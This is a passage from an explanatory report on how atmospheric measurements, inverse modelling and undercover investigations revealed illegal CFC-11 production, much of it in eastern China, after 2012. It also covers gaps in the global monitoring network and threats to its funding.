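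HFCs are also harder to police than the chemicals they replaced. Developing countries reported using eight HCFCs in 2013, but 58 HFCs and blends in 2023. Some countries have banned the disposable cylinders in which smugglers often sell their gas, so an inspector who finds one in a shop can tell that it is illegal without knowing its history.

Licensing covers gas only when it crosses the border. Since 2021 Germany has required every seller in the supply chain to have documents linking its HFCs to a quota. Such documents can be forged. In 1997 Taifun's main supplier offered investigators fake recycling certificates along with its CFCs. The Environmental Investigation Agency therefore wants a digital system that tracks the gas and its quota to the final customer.

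## How air samples revealed new CFC-11 production

The first evidence of secret CFC-11 production came from air that scientists had collected in places such as Hawaii and Antarctica. Licences and customs checks could not expose a factory that sold its CFC-11 to foam makers in the same country. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) that global emissions had risen by about a quarter after 2012. But governments had reported making less than 0.5 gigagrams (Gg, or thousands of tonnes) in every year since 2010.

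### The two networks

Two programmes measure CFC-11 around the world. NOAA's began analysing weekly air samples from five sites in 1977. The other, now called the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE), started in 1978 with instruments at five stations. *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* lists AGAGE's current core remote stations as Mace Head in Ireland, Trinidad Head in California, Ragged Point in Barbados, Cape Matatula in American Samoa and Cape Grim in Tasmania.

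NOAA's staff and partners fill pairs of glass or steel flasks at 12 remote sites, from the Canadian Arctic to the South Pole, about once a week when the wind blows from a clean direction. They send the flasks to a laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, where a gas chromatograph passes the air through a long, narrow tube. Different gases travel through the tube at different speeds, so a detector can measure each one separately. The laboratory runs the samples on two instruments with different detectors, and automatic instruments at six of the sites measure the air several times a day, which gives NOAA three partly independent records.

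In 2016, about 230 of every trillion molecules in the air were CFC-11, or 230 parts per trillion (ppt). Two flasks filled together typically agree to within 0.25 ppt. Keeping the instruments consistent from year to year is harder, because a slow drift in calibration would look like a change in the air. To check for drift, NOAA repeatedly analyses air from the same sealed cylinders. Montzka and colleagues estimate that the records stayed consistent to within 0.1 or 0.2 ppt from 2010 to 2017, while the change they reported was about 1 ppt a year.

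Having a second network also helps. Between 2008 and 2012, some of NOAA's instruments showed CFC-11 falling about 0.2 ppt a year faster than AGAGE's did. The difference almost disappeared after NOAA revised its calibration scale in 2016.

### From concentrations to emissions

A few stations can track CFC-11 throughout the atmosphere because the gas lasts more than half a century, while air mixes between the hemispheres in about a year. The concentration of CFC-11 differs by only about 1 per cent from pole to pole, according to *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*, a 2021 assessment for the treaty's parties by Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues. Almost nothing destroys the gas below the stratosphere, where more than 80 per cent of the atmosphere's mass lies. The stations must be far from factories and cities, or they would measure local pollution.

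Montzka and colleagues tested whether their network was large enough by recalculating the global average many times, each time with a random selection of sites. The averages varied by 0.1 to 0.2 ppt, which corresponds to an uncertainty of 1.5 to 3 Gg in a year's emissions.

To calculate emissions, scientists need to know how much the concentration changed and how much CFC-11 the atmosphere destroyed. In the simplest version, the atmosphere is a single well-mixed box:

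$$E = 24 \times \left(\frac{\Delta C}{\Delta t} + \frac{C}{\tau}\right)$$

*E* is emissions in gigagrams (Gg) a year, *C* is the concentration in ppt, Δ*C*/Δ*t* is its change per year, and *τ* is the lifetime of CFC-11 in years. The factor of 24 converts ppt into gigagrams. The atmosphere contains about 1.8 × 10²⁰ moles of air, so 1 ppt of CFC-11 is about 1.8 × 10⁸ moles. At 137 grams a mole, that weighs between 24 and 25 Gg.

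From 2002 to 2012 the concentration averaged about 245 ppt and fell by 2.1 ppt a year. With the lifetime of 57.5 years that Montzka and colleagues used, emissions were:

$$24 \times \left(-2.1 + \frac{245}{57.5}\right) = 24 \times (-2.1 + 4.26) \approx 52 \text{ Gg a year}$$

From mid-2015 to mid-2017 the concentration was about 230 ppt and fell by only 1.0 ppt a year:

$$24 \times \left(-1.0 + \frac{230}{57.5}\right) = 24 \times (-1.0 + 4.0) = 72 \text{ Gg a year}$$

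The atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 fell in both periods because the atmosphere destroyed more than the world emitted. The extra emissions only slowed the decline, so detecting them required knowing how fast the concentration would have fallen without them.

Montzka and colleagues published slightly different figures: 54 ± 3 Gg a year for 2002 to 2012 and 67 ± 3 for 2014 to 2016, an increase of 13 ± 5. Rounding is enough to explain the difference for the earlier period, since a fall of 2.0 ppt a year instead of 2.1 would give 54. The later periods differ slightly, and a fall of 1.2 ppt a year, which is within the measurement uncertainty, would give 67.

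The single-box model also treats the surface concentration as that of the whole atmosphere, which causes an error when the trend changes, because air takes time to reach the stratosphere. When the decline slowed at the surface, the stratosphere was still adjusting, so the total amount of CFC-11 was probably falling faster than the surface figure suggests. If the concentration in the stratosphere had still been falling by the full 2.1 ppt a year, the correction would be about 5 Gg, but the actual correction is probably smaller. Montzka and colleagues used three boxes, one for the lower atmosphere of each hemisphere and one for the stratosphere. A 12-box model gave nearly the same results.

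The lifetime is much less certain than the concentration. Its likely range is 43 to 67 years, and the choice has a large effect on the single-box results:

| Assumed lifetime | Emissions, 2002–2012 (Gg a year) | Emissions, mid-2015 to mid-2017 (Gg a year) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 years | 86 | 104 | 18 |
| 52 years | 63 | 82 | 19 |
| 57.5 years | 52 | 72 | 20 |
| 67 years | 37 | 58 | 21 |

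Estimates of CFC-11 emissions are uncertain by a factor of about two, but an error in the gas's assumed atmospheric lifetime hardly changes the estimated increase, because it shifts the estimates for both periods by almost the same amount. Air measurements could therefore provide good evidence that emissions had risen, even though scientists did not know exactly how high they were.

### The slower decline

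As the bank shrank, the concentration of CFC-11 should have fallen faster each year. Projections made in the 2000s and early 2010s showed the decline speeding up by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Instead, the rate of decline stayed constant for a decade and then dropped by half. NOAA's fact sheet on the discovery, *An unexpected and persistent increases in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), gives an expected fall of 2.5 ppt a year for 2015 to 2017, compared with a measured fall of 1.1 ppt a year.

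Montzka and colleagues set their emission estimates beside the production that countries had reported to UNEP, including any for use as feedstock:

| Year | Estimated emissions (Gg) | Reported production (Gg) |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 69.5 | 54.1 |
| 2002 | 54.4 | 31.8 |
| 2007 | 51.6 | 2.8 |
| 2010 | 51.1 | 0.4 |
| 2012 | 50.9 | 0.3 |
| 2013 | 58.7 | 0.0 |
| 2014 | 68.9 | 0.1 |
| 2016 | 68.0 | no figure yet |

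By 2014, emissions were back at their level in 1999, a year when countries reported making 54 Gg. The table also shows that reported annual production fell by more than 30 Gg between 2002 and 2012, yet emissions barely changed. A change in the circulation of the stratosphere after 2000, which lasted about six years, may partly explain this. A later calculation, which Chipperfield and colleagues cite, corrected for such changes and showed emissions falling slowly in that decade.

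Other instruments confirmed the slowdown after 2012. A satellite instrument that identifies gases by the infrared light they absorb recorded CFC-11 falling by 1.2 per cent a year at first and by about 0.5 per cent after 2012. Ground-based measurements at Jungfraujoch, high in the Swiss Alps, used a similar technique and showed the decline slowing from 1.1 to 0.7 per cent a year. Neither set of measurements depends on NOAA's flasks or calibration cylinders. But a slower decline can result from the atmosphere destroying less CFC-11 rather than from higher emissions. The distribution of the gas was better evidence of which had happened.

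### The gap between the hemispheres

About 95 per cent of CFC-11 emissions come from the northern hemisphere. Because the gas takes about a year to cross the equator, concentrations are always slightly higher in the north, and the gap grows when northern emissions grow. The gap had been narrowing as emissions fell, but it then widened from 1.8 parts per trillion in 2012 to an average of 2.9 between 2014 and 2017.

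Slower air exchange between the hemispheres could also have widened the gap. Montzka and colleagues calculated that the exchange time would have had to rise from 1.1 years to 1.7 to explain the widening. A slowdown would also have affected other industrial gases, so they checked two, HCFC-22 and HFC-134a, and found that any change in the exchange time had been less than 10 per cent.

The gap is better evidence that emissions rose than of how much they rose. In the record since 1978, each extra gigagram of yearly emissions was associated with a gap about 0.036 ppt wider. An increase of 13 Gg should therefore have widened it by roughly 0.5 ppt, but the measured change was about twice that. Simulations of the gap also varied widely, depending on where in the northern hemisphere the emissions were placed and how the model mixed the air.

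### Polluted air at Mauna Loa

The Mauna Loa Observatory stands 3,400 metres up a volcano in Hawaii. Its air is usually clean, but in autumn the winds sometimes bring pollution across the Pacific from Asia. These plumes contain HCFC-22 and dichloromethane, an industrial solvent, both of which eastern Asia emits in large amounts. The concentrations of the two gases had risen and fallen together every autumn since 2009, but CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them only after 2012.

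Montzka and colleagues traced the winds backwards and found that air from eastern Asia had strongly influenced the samples high in these gases. This air arrived by the same route in 2011 and 2016, which makes the comparison between those years persuasive. It carried extra HCFC-22 in both years but a matching rise in CFC-11 only in 2016, a pattern that a slowdown in the stratosphere could not have produced.

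The team acknowledged that Hawaii is too far from Asia for them to identify a country with confidence from samples taken there. They used the ratio of CFC-11 to HCFC-22 to estimate that China emitted roughly 30 to 40 Gg of CFC-11 a year, 10 to 35 Gg more than earlier estimates for 2008 and 2009. That increase could account for the whole global rise, but the range is too wide to confirm that it does. Stations closer to the source later provided better evidence.

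### Could the winds explain it?

CFC-11 breaks down in the stratosphere, so air that sinks from there contains less of it and dilutes the air below. If this exchange of air weakens for a few years, the surface concentration falls more slowly, and a model that assumes steady winds will overestimate emissions.

One known cause is the quasi-biennial oscillation, an alternating wind pattern high above the tropics. NOAA later described it as the main cause of variations in such gases at the surface over one to five years. *The Stratospheric Quasi-Biennial Oscillation Influence on Trace Gases at the Earth's Surface*, a 2019 NOAA presentation, put the error from ignoring it at 5 to 15 Gg of CFC-11 a year. Chipperfield and colleagues cite a smaller estimate, about 6 Gg on average and up to 10. By either estimate, the effect of the winds in a single year could be mistaken for most or all of the reported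 increase. The winds were unusual in 2015 and 2016, which also had a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific.

NOAA's scientists knew of the problem before they published their 2018 paper. Ray, Daniel and colleagues were already testing its effect on emission estimates in 2017. For the paper, the team ran two three-dimensional models of the atmosphere using each year's observed winds. They did one set of runs with emissions rising after 2012, as the three-box model had calculated, and another with emissions held at the 2012 level.

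With constant emissions, the simulated concentration fell too fast and the gap between the hemispheres did not widen. With the full increase in emissions, the concentration fell too slowly. Most of this mismatch disappeared when the team repeated the winds of 2012 in every later year, so the weather had evidently contributed to the slowdown. Montzka and colleagues concluded that their figure of 13 Gg could be up to 50 per cent too high, which would still leave about 6.5 Gg a year of extra emissions that the weather did not explain.

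Later work reduced this doubt about the size of the increase. Chipperfield and colleagues used both networks' data, corrected each year for the winds, and report an increase of 13 ± 7 Gg between 2008–2012 and 2014–2017. They say this result replaces the suggestion that the winds could explain half of the increase. The wider margin is one standard deviation, so the global total alone would leave some doubt that emissions had risen at all, but the change at Mauna Loa makes it hard to believe that they had not.

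Without the wind correction, data from both networks showed a rise in emissions, but one gave an increase of 11 ± 3 Gg and the other 17 ± 3 Gg. Chipperfield and colleagues attribute the higher figure to NOAA in one passage and to AGAGE in another.

### Leaks from old foam

Old foam and equipment still held a great deal of CFC-11, and a faster release from this bank would not have broken the treaty. Montzka and colleagues started from an estimate of 1,420 Gg in the bank in 2008. Emissions that year were 55 Gg, or 3.9 per cent of it. If countries' production reports were accurate, almost nothing refilled the bank, and by the start of 2016 the emissions in between would have reduced it to about 960 Gg. To produce the 68 Gg measured in 2016, it would have had to leak:

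$$\frac{68}{960} \approx 7.1\% \text{ a year}$$

The same calculation gives 4.2 per cent for 2012, so most of the acceleration would have come in only four years. NOAA considered a doubling of the leak rate very unlikely. Demolishing old buildings releases CFC-11, but demolition is gradual, and an increase from it should have begun in the developed countries that used most of the gas in the 1970s. American emissions, however, fell between 2008 and 2014. Stockpiles outside foam were thought too small to have supplied a large new market.

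The weak point in this argument is the size of the bank. The figure of 1,420 Gg came from an inventory of products and their leak rates. Analysts can also estimate the bank by subtracting decades of emissions from decades of production, but small errors accumulate. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* (Lickley, Solomon and colleagues, 2020) shows that raising all past production by 5 per cent makes the calculated bank in 2011 about 50 per cent larger. The assumed atmospheric lifetime of CFC-11 matters just as much. A constant lifetime of 45 years gives an empty bank by 2010, while longer lifetimes that change over time give a bank of close to 1,000 Gg.

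Lickley and colleagues therefore used a Bayesian method. They started with a range of plausible values for production, leak rates and other inputs, and gave more weight to the combinations that best reproduced the emissions inferred from air measurements. They found that the CFC-11 bank was probably larger than scientific assessments had assumed, partly because past production had probably been about 13 per cent higher than the figures those assessments used. A larger bank could explain most of the emissions up to 2012, which makes those emissions less suspicious. It could not explain the rise that followed, because a larger bank would increase emissions every year rather than cause a sudden rise.

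### Accidental production

Chemical plants can also make CFC-11 by accident, for example as a by-product of manufacturing HCFC-22. Montzka and colleagues expected the amounts to be fairly small and thought that plants would capture most or all of the CFC-11 and recycle or destroy it. This is the least thoroughly tested part of their case, because it rests on expectations rather than measurements. But the treaty also requires countries to report accidental production, and none had reported anything close to the missing amount, so an accident on this scale would still have been unreported production.

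The researchers had no direct evidence of a factory. They inferred new production because, unlike the alternatives, it fitted all the measurements, and their paper says only that the emissions "suggest" it.

### What made detection possible

The calculation depends on CFC-11 having no large natural sources, because a change in natural emissions could otherwise be mistaken for illegal production. Scientists confirmed this by analysing air trapped in old, compacted snow. The oldest samples, from before industrial production, contained no measurable CFC-11, so volcanoes and other natural processes cannot emit much of it.

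Detection also required a baseline, an estimate of what emissions would have been if everyone had complied. Chipperfield and colleagues calculate that emissions from 2012 to 2019 exceeded the 2008–2012 average by a total of 70 Gg. But emissions from the bank should have fallen each year, and compared with that expected decline, the same measurements give an excess of between 120 and 440 Gg. *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions* identifies uncertain leak rates and lifetimes as the main limits on estimating illicit emissions.

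Changes in emissions are harder to detect when the baseline is poor, as it is for carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. Its global emissions have been higher than expected for many years, for reasons scientists do not fully understand, and the networks' estimates vary from year to year. When emissions from East Asia fell by about 5 Gg between 2016 and 2019, the global figures showed no corresponding drop.

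Researchers could compare the new CFC-11 trend with four decades of measurements, but they still needed several years of data to distinguish the effects of emissions from those of the winds. Emissions began to rise in 2013, and Montzka and colleagues submitted their paper in November 2017.

A smaller operation might have escaped notice. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that 25 to 45 per cent of CFC-11 escapes while factories make it and turn it into insulating foam, and the rest stays in the foam. The Volgograd plant that exceeded its Russian quota in 1997 made about 7 Gg of CFCs that year. A secret plant of the same size supplying foam makers would at first add about 1.8 to 3.2 Gg to yearly emissions, less than the ± 5 Gg uncertainty in the 2018 estimate. At the same escape rates, the 13 Gg increase implies unreported production of roughly 29 to 52 Gg a year, or four to seven times the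 output of the Volgograd plant.

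## How the emissions were traced to eastern China

The global networks had shown that CFC-11 emissions rose after 2012, and the plumes at Mauna Loa suggested that some of the increase came from eastern Asia. To find the source, scientists needed frequent measurements from stations close enough to catch polluted air before it mixed with the rest of the atmosphere. Stations on a South Korean island and a Japanese island had been taking such measurements since before the rise. In a 2019 paper in *Nature*, Rigby and colleagues used these measurements to trace roughly half of the global increase to eastern China.

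### Catching a plume

Air reaching a measuring station contains a background level of CFC-11, plus any it has picked up from sources along the way. At a station downwind of an industrial region, the concentration jumps when a plume passes and then falls back. But plumes spread out as they travel. According to Chipperfield and colleagues, scientists can usually estimate the size and location of emissions only within about 1,000 kilometres of a station.

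Weekly flask samples miss most plumes. AGAGE's automatic instruments measure the air about every two hours, or nearly 4,400 times a year if they run without interruption, compared with 52 times for weekly flasks. In the United States, NOAA collects flasks almost daily at many sites.

### Gosan, Hateruma and the rest of the world

The Gosan station is on the south-western tip of Jeju, a South Korean island, facing the East China Sea. Japan's National Institute for Environmental Studies runs the other station, which is on Hateruma, a small island in the far south of Japan. At Gosan, the spikes in CFC-11 stayed about the same size from 2008 to 2012 and then grew. Between 2013 and 2017, some reached 50 to 70 ppt above the background. The change in the global trend had been only about 1 ppt a year.

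China had a station much closer to the source, at Shangdianzi near Beijing. The CFC-11 spikes it recorded did not change between 2007 and 2010, but local contamination interrupted the record in mid-2011, before emissions rose.

Measurements elsewhere showed no comparable increase. Chipperfield and colleagues bring together these estimates:

| Region | Measurements | CFC-11 emissions (Gg a year) | Trend |
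|---|---|---|---|
| United States | flasks from 22 surface sites and 15 flight locations | 4.5 ± 0.7 in 2014 | falling from 2008 to 2014 |
| North-western Europe | Mace Head, Ireland | about 2.2, average for 2008–2017 | apparently falling |
| Australia | Cape Grim, Tasmania | about 0.3, average for 2004–2018 | no trend after 2010 |
| India | 175 air samples from aircraft, summer 2016 | 1.7 (range 0.8–3.1) | unknown |

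Some of this evidence is limited. The American estimates stop in 2014, although the pollution spikes there became smaller afterwards. The European figure has no stated margin of error, and the Australian one is extrapolated from an area with 38 per cent of the population. Two months of flights over northern India could not show whether emissions there had changed. But even 3.1 Gg, the top of the Indian range, is less than a quarter of the 13 Gg global increase.

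### How inverse modelling works

A spike at Gosan could come from a small source nearby or a large one farther away. To tell them apart, scientists combine many measurements with records of the wind, a technique called inverse modelling.

Researchers first estimate the background and subtract it from each measurement. A transport model, which simulates winds and turbulence from weather data, then calculates where the air had been. This produces a "footprint", a map of how much a source of a given strength in each place would add to that measurement. The model can ignore the destruction of CFC-11, because the gas lasts for decades and a plume crosses the region in days.

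The analysts also need a starting estimate of each region's emissions, called a prior, which they may base on industrial activity. They give it a margin of uncertainty. Finally, they use Bayesian statistics to find the emissions that best fit both the prior and the measurements, giving less weight to whatever is more uncertain.

For example, suppose that a station receives air from two regions, A and B. The prior for each is 5 Gg a year, with an uncertainty of 3 Gg. On Monday the wind blows mainly from A, so each gigagram of A's yearly emissions adds 2 ppt to the measurement and each gigagram of B's adds 1 ppt. On Thursday the wind has shifted and the numbers are reversed. If the prior were correct, the station would measure 15 ppt above the background on both days. It actually measures 25 ppt on Monday and 20 ppt on Thursday:

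$$2A + B = 25, \qquad A + 2B = 20$$

These equations have an exact solution, with A emitting 10 Gg and B emitting 5. But the measurements and the transport model contain errors, which in this example amount to 3 ppt on each day. The analysts therefore look for the values of A and B that make the following score as low as possible:

$$\frac{(A-5)^2}{3^2} + \frac{(B-5)^2}{3^2} + \frac{(25-2A-B)^2}{3^2} + \frac{(20-A-2B)^2}{3^2}$$

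The first two terms increase as the estimates move away from the prior, and the last two increase as the estimates fit the measurements less well.

| | A (Gg) | B (Gg) | Predicted Monday (ppt) | Predicted Thursday (ppt) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 5 | 5 | 15 | 15 | 13.9 |
| Exact fit to the measurements | 10 | 5 | 25 | 20 | 2.8 |
| Best compromise | 8.5 | 6 | 23 | 20.5 | 1.9 |

The best compromise correctly shows that A emits more than expected, but the prior keeps the estimate for A below 10 Gg and shifts some of the excess to B. The prior matters less with more data. If the station recorded 100 such pairs of measurements with independent errors, the estimates would be 9.97 Gg for A and 5.02 Gg for B.

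Some problems remain no matter how many measurements are taken. If the wind never brought air from a third region, C, the estimate for C would stay at its prior. If A and B were neighbours and every plume crossed both equally, the measurements would show their total emissions but not how much came from each. Errors in the transport model also remain, because the same error can affect hundreds of measurements and will not average out. Chipperfield and colleagues consider these errors much larger than those of the instruments, and hard to quantify.

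### The rise in eastern China

Rigby and colleagues used two transport models, with two different sets of weather data, to see how much their results depended on the choice of model. Four research groups then each estimated the emissions with a different inversion method.

The analysis covered only areas from which the wind regularly reached Gosan or Hateruma. These were the Korean peninsula, western Japan and part of eastern mainland China made up of the provinces of Anhui, Hebei, Jiangsu, Liaoning, Shandong and Zhejiang and the cities of Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin. About 35 per cent of China's population lived in this part of the country.

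All four groups found that emissions from eastern China had risen. Their average estimate rose from 6.4 Gg a year in 2008–2012 to 13.4 Gg a year in 2014–2017, an increase of 7.0 ± 3.0 Gg a year. The largest increase was in and around Shandong and Hebei. Emissions from Korea and western Japan did not rise significantly.

The agreement between the groups shows that the result did not depend on one statistical method, but it does not rule out an error in the shared measurements or in both transport models. Adcock and colleagues provided a better check in 2020. They used separate air samples from Taiwan and compared CFC-11 with another gas whose emissions were better known. If the extra CFC-11 in a plume weighs a tenth as much as the extra amount of the other gas, and the region emits 70 Gg of the other gas a year, then the region emits about 7 Gg of CFC-11 a year. They found that emissions rose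 by 7 ± 5 Gg a year between 2008–2011 and 2014–2018, which has a wide margin but the same central estimate as the earlier result.

To work out eastern China's share of the global rise, Rigby and colleagues compared their 7 Gg with the increases calculated from the two global networks, 11 and 17 Gg:

$$\frac{7}{17} \approx 41\%, \qquad \frac{7}{11} \approx 64\%$$

The reported range for eastern China's share of the global increase, 40 to 60 per cent, reflects the difference between the networks but leaves out the uncertainty in the Chinese figure. An increase of 4 Gg in eastern China would be only 24 per cent of the higher global estimate, while 10 Gg would be 91 per cent of the lower one. After scientists corrected the global figure for changes in the winds, Park and colleagues revised the share in 2021 to 60 ± 40 per cent. Eastern China was clearly a major source, but its exact share is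 uncertain.

### Why old foam was an unlikely source

Buildings and cooling equipment in eastern China still contained CFC-11 from before the ban. An earlier study estimated from reported consumption and leak rates that this stored CFC-11, called the bank, totalled 54 Gg across all of China in 2013. But eastern China alone emitted 56 ± 7 Gg between 2014 and 2017. The bank could explain these emissions only if all of China's stored CFC-11 had been in the eastern region and had escaped within four years.

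The bank could have been larger than estimated, since the estimates would not include unreported consumption. Rigby and colleagues argued that even a substantially larger bank would have had to start leaking about ten times as fast within five years, for example because of a sudden wave of demolition. They considered this highly unlikely.

The smaller the bank, the more its leak rate would have had to increase. Suppose that the bank lost 6.4 Gg a year before emissions rose and 13.4 Gg a year from 2014, with no new supply. By 2017, the share lost each year would have risen from 12 to 97 per cent for a bank of 54 Gg, from 6 to 20 per cent for one twice as large, and from 1.2 to 2.7 per cent for one ten times as large. The argument is therefore weaker if the bank was very large. But even then, the leak rate would have had to more than double within a few years, and nothing similar happened in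 the other regions that scientists monitored.

The region's emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12, two chemicals associated with making CFC-11, also changed in ways that fit new production. The treaty's technical experts concluded from a separate review of the bank's size and leak rates that someone had probably made new CFC-11.

### What remained unknown

The measurements could identify provinces but not individual factories. Plumes from neighbouring sites mix on the way to Jeju, and the transport models are not accurate enough to separate them.

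The atmospheric measurements showed where CFC-11 was emitted, not where it was made. Foam makers release some CFC-11 when they use it, so CFC-11 made in one province could be emitted in another. A well-sealed chemical plant might hardly show up in the measurements, even if its customers' factories did. Someone still had to investigate on the ground to find the producers.

The other major gap was the source of the rest of the global increase. If eastern China accounted for 7 of the 13 Gg, about 6 Gg came from elsewhere. Chipperfield and colleagues think emissions probably also rose in areas the stations could not monitor. These areas include most of China, since the study did not cover the western and southern provinces. But the margins of error are wide enough that eastern China could have been responsible for the whole increase.

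The researchers were also lucky in the location of the source. Two of them wrote in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced ‘mystery emissions’ of CFCs back to eastern China* that the puzzle would have remained unsolved if the main sources had been a few hundred kilometres further west or south, or in India, Russia, South America or most of Africa.

### Gaps in the network

NRDC's *World Ozone and Climate Treaty Needs More Eyes on the Sky* quotes a 2020 report by government ozone researchers, who found that station coverage was largely absent in:

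- eastern Europe
- western, southern and central Asia, and large parts of South-East Asia
- all of South America and parts of North America
- most of Africa
- Australia and New Zealand

The inclusion of Australia may seem odd, given the station at Cape Grim, but that station covers only the south of the country.

The parties began to address these gaps in 2021, when they asked for a study of options and costs. Dulguerov, Kaveri and Moreno Valero (2026), in *Expanding the Watch*, describe how later decisions moved from mapping possible locations to planning pilot projects. By July 2026, an expert committee had chosen ten locations that would fill the main gaps, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Enhancing the regional atmospheric monitoring of substances controlled by the Montreal Protocol* (2026):

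| Priority | Possible host countries |
|---|---|
| First five | India or Bangladesh; Vietnam; Botswana or South Africa; Saudi Arabia; Brazil or Argentina |
| Later | Algeria; Mexico; Ecuador; Russia; Nigeria |

The committee consulted officials and scientists in Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Vietnam. By July only Brazil, South Africa and Vietnam had told the Secretariat they were interested in going further. A station needs the host government's cooperation, so a country that does not want its emissions measured can refuse to host one. Its neighbours may still be able to measure them, as South Korea and Japan did for eastern China.

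To keep initial costs low, the plan begins with scientists simulating what a station at the proposed site would detect in each season, since a change in the prevailing wind can bring air from a different region. Local staff then fill flasks twice a week for about six months. If the site works well, they sample more often, and after 6 to 24 months of sampling the organisers can consider installing an automatic instrument. The site also needs reliable electricity, air conditioning, an internet connection and security, and the flasks must clear customs to reach a laboratory.

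Eight years after scientists reported the rise in CFC-11, this programme was still assessing sites. Some related work was further along. Georgetown University had a flask-sampling project with seven sites, a new European calibration centre had secured funding, and another was planned in China. Calibration centres keep instruments in different countries consistent, so a new station's results can be combined with older records.

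In June 2026 the Multilateral Fund agreed to support pilot monitoring projects, and the organisers also expected money from the European Union. But the Fund's budget for 2027 to 2029 is smaller, so monitoring will have to compete for money with the replacement of HCFCs and HFCs.

### Funding for the existing stations

The existing networks depend heavily on American public money, which the Trump administration tried to cut. Its 2026 budget proposal would have eliminated NOAA's research laboratories and reduced NASA's science spending by nearly half. In January, Freedman (2026) reported in *Trump wants to slash funding for federal climate and weather research* that Congress was about to reject both cuts. The bill gave NOAA's research office $634 million and cut NASA's science budget by only about 1 per cent.

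In April the University of Colorado institute that helps staff NOAA's Global Monitoring Laboratory in Boulder said NOAA had paused all grant actions, which held up some of the money. Its director warned that employees would be furloughed if no funds arrived by 15 May, according to Newsmax's *Trump Admin Freezes NOAA Funding; Scientists Warn of Fallout* (2026). Measurements missed during a gap cannot be made later, and he said a break in the observations would be much easier to cause than to repair.

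For 2027, the administration again proposed closing NOAA's research office. Grist's *What federal cuts to science funding could mean for the Great Lakes* reports that a House Appropriations Committee bill would give NOAA $1.3 billion more than the president requested but $300 million less than the year before. *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents* (Gerard, 2026) explains that the Senate's draft, published in November 2026, would keep the office and hold NOAA's and NASA's budgets roughly steady or raise them slightly. Congress therefore seems likely to keep funding the measurements, but the April freeze affected money it had already approved.

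## What investigators found in China's foam industry

In the summer of 2018, a year before a study traced much of the new CFC-11 to Shandong and Hebei, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA) and the New York Times began looking for its makers and users in China. Both found companies that admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. Neither could measure how much the whole industry used, and in 2019 the Chinese government still argued that its inspectors had found far too little to explain the emissions.

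### Posing as buyers

Makers of rigid polyurethane foam mix two liquids. One contains an isocyanate. The other, which the Chinese trade calls the "white agent", contains polyols and the blowing agent, the chemical that forms the bubbles. A foam maker can buy the white agent ready-mixed, so the supplier may decide whether the foam contains CFC-11.

EIA found foam makers and suppliers through online business platforms, and its report *Blowing it* (2018) drew on conversations in which its researchers posed as buyers. According to Caixin's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019), EIA contacted 25 companies, 21 replied, and 18 of those said they used CFC-11. EIA's own summary mentions only the 18 companies, in ten provinces, and some news reports give the impression that EIA investigated 18 factories and all of them confessed. An earlier count, from June 2018, was eight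 factories in four provinces.

Cooling Post's *CFC11 in China a “massive crime”* reports that one company told EIA it used CFC-11 in an estimated 99 per cent of its products and got it from unlicensed factories hidden in Inner Mongolia. Another said it kept a stockpile of the legal alternative "just for show" in case inspectors came. A third said local officials called before municipal inspections and told it to shut down. Foam companies were reluctant to say where their CFC-11 came from, and one described producers who moved frequently to avoid inspectors.

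In November 2018 EIA published laboratory tests of foam samples from three Chinese companies. All the samples contained CFC-11. The companies had supplied the samples themselves, according to EIA's *Tip of the Iceberg*.

EIA also estimated that the Chinese foam industry emitted between 10,307 and 12,165 tonnes of CFC-11 a year from 2012 to 2017, enough to explain most of the global increase. Feng's *Ozone-depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty* gives this range as a figure for production, but Caixin describes it as emissions, which fits EIA's claim better. China's representatives said they could not confirm the calculation.

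### Shandong's own records

The New York Times reported from Xingfu, a town in Shandong with about 1,700 businesses that make cooking and refrigeration equipment, in an article Pulse republished as *In a high-stakes environmental whodunit, many clues point to china*. Zhang Wenbo, who owned a refrigerator factory, and many other small manufacturers said they had used CFC-11 widely until recently. "Nobody came to check what we were using, so we thought it was OK," Zhang said. During the interview, four officials walked in, handed him a leaflet that warned against using CFC-11 and other violations, and ordered his factory to close.

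Local officials had already documented the problem. A Shandong environment office reported "quite vigorous illegal production" of CFC-11 in 2016. A year later Shao Changying, a provincial environment official, wrote that the foam industry was still using a large volume of it. In the roughly two years to 2015, the province had shut 15 illegal makers of CFC-11 and a similar chemical, but by then the courts had convicted only two people. According to a court verdict, one plant made 1,100 tonnes of CFC-11 in 11 months and dumped toxic waste that killed fish at nearby farms.

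These records are better evidence than the interviews. The officials wrote them before scientists had reported any rise in emissions, and had little reason to exaggerate their own enforcement failures.

UN Environment (2018) responded that illegal production demanded decisive action, but also called for more research into other causes. David Sherry, a British expert on ozone chemicals who had worked in China, doubted that foam production could explain the emissions because he thought the amount was very large "to appear so suddenly".

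### What the admissions can support

These admissions are weaker evidence than an admission of lawbreaking usually is, because the companies thought they were talking to customers. Telling a customer that everybody uses CFC-11 makes it sound normal and safe to buy. EIA also sampled only companies it could find online, and it mixed foam makers with their suppliers. If the 21 companies that replied had been a random sample of the industry, 18 admissions would put the true share of users between about 64 and 97 per cent, but no such range can be calculated for a sample chosen this way.

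At least one of the sellers' claims about the market cannot be right. The company that used CFC-11 in 99 per cent of its products also estimated that the market contained ten times as much CFC-11 as HCFC-141b, the main legal alternative. China reported using about 36,000 tonnes of HCFC-141b in 2017, so the estimate implies some 360,000 tonnes of CFC-11, close to the world's peak production in the late 1980s. If only a quarter of that had escaped during manufacture, China would have emitted 90,000 tonnes a year, more than the 67,000 tonnes that Montzka and colleagues calculated for the entire world, including leaks from old foam.

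The laboratory tests show that three companies were not bluffing, but they did not measure how much CFC-11 those companies used. The admissions and the Shandong records together establish that CFC-11 was easy to buy and that companies in many provinces dealt in it. Its market share has to be estimated from other evidence.

### The price of HCFC-141b

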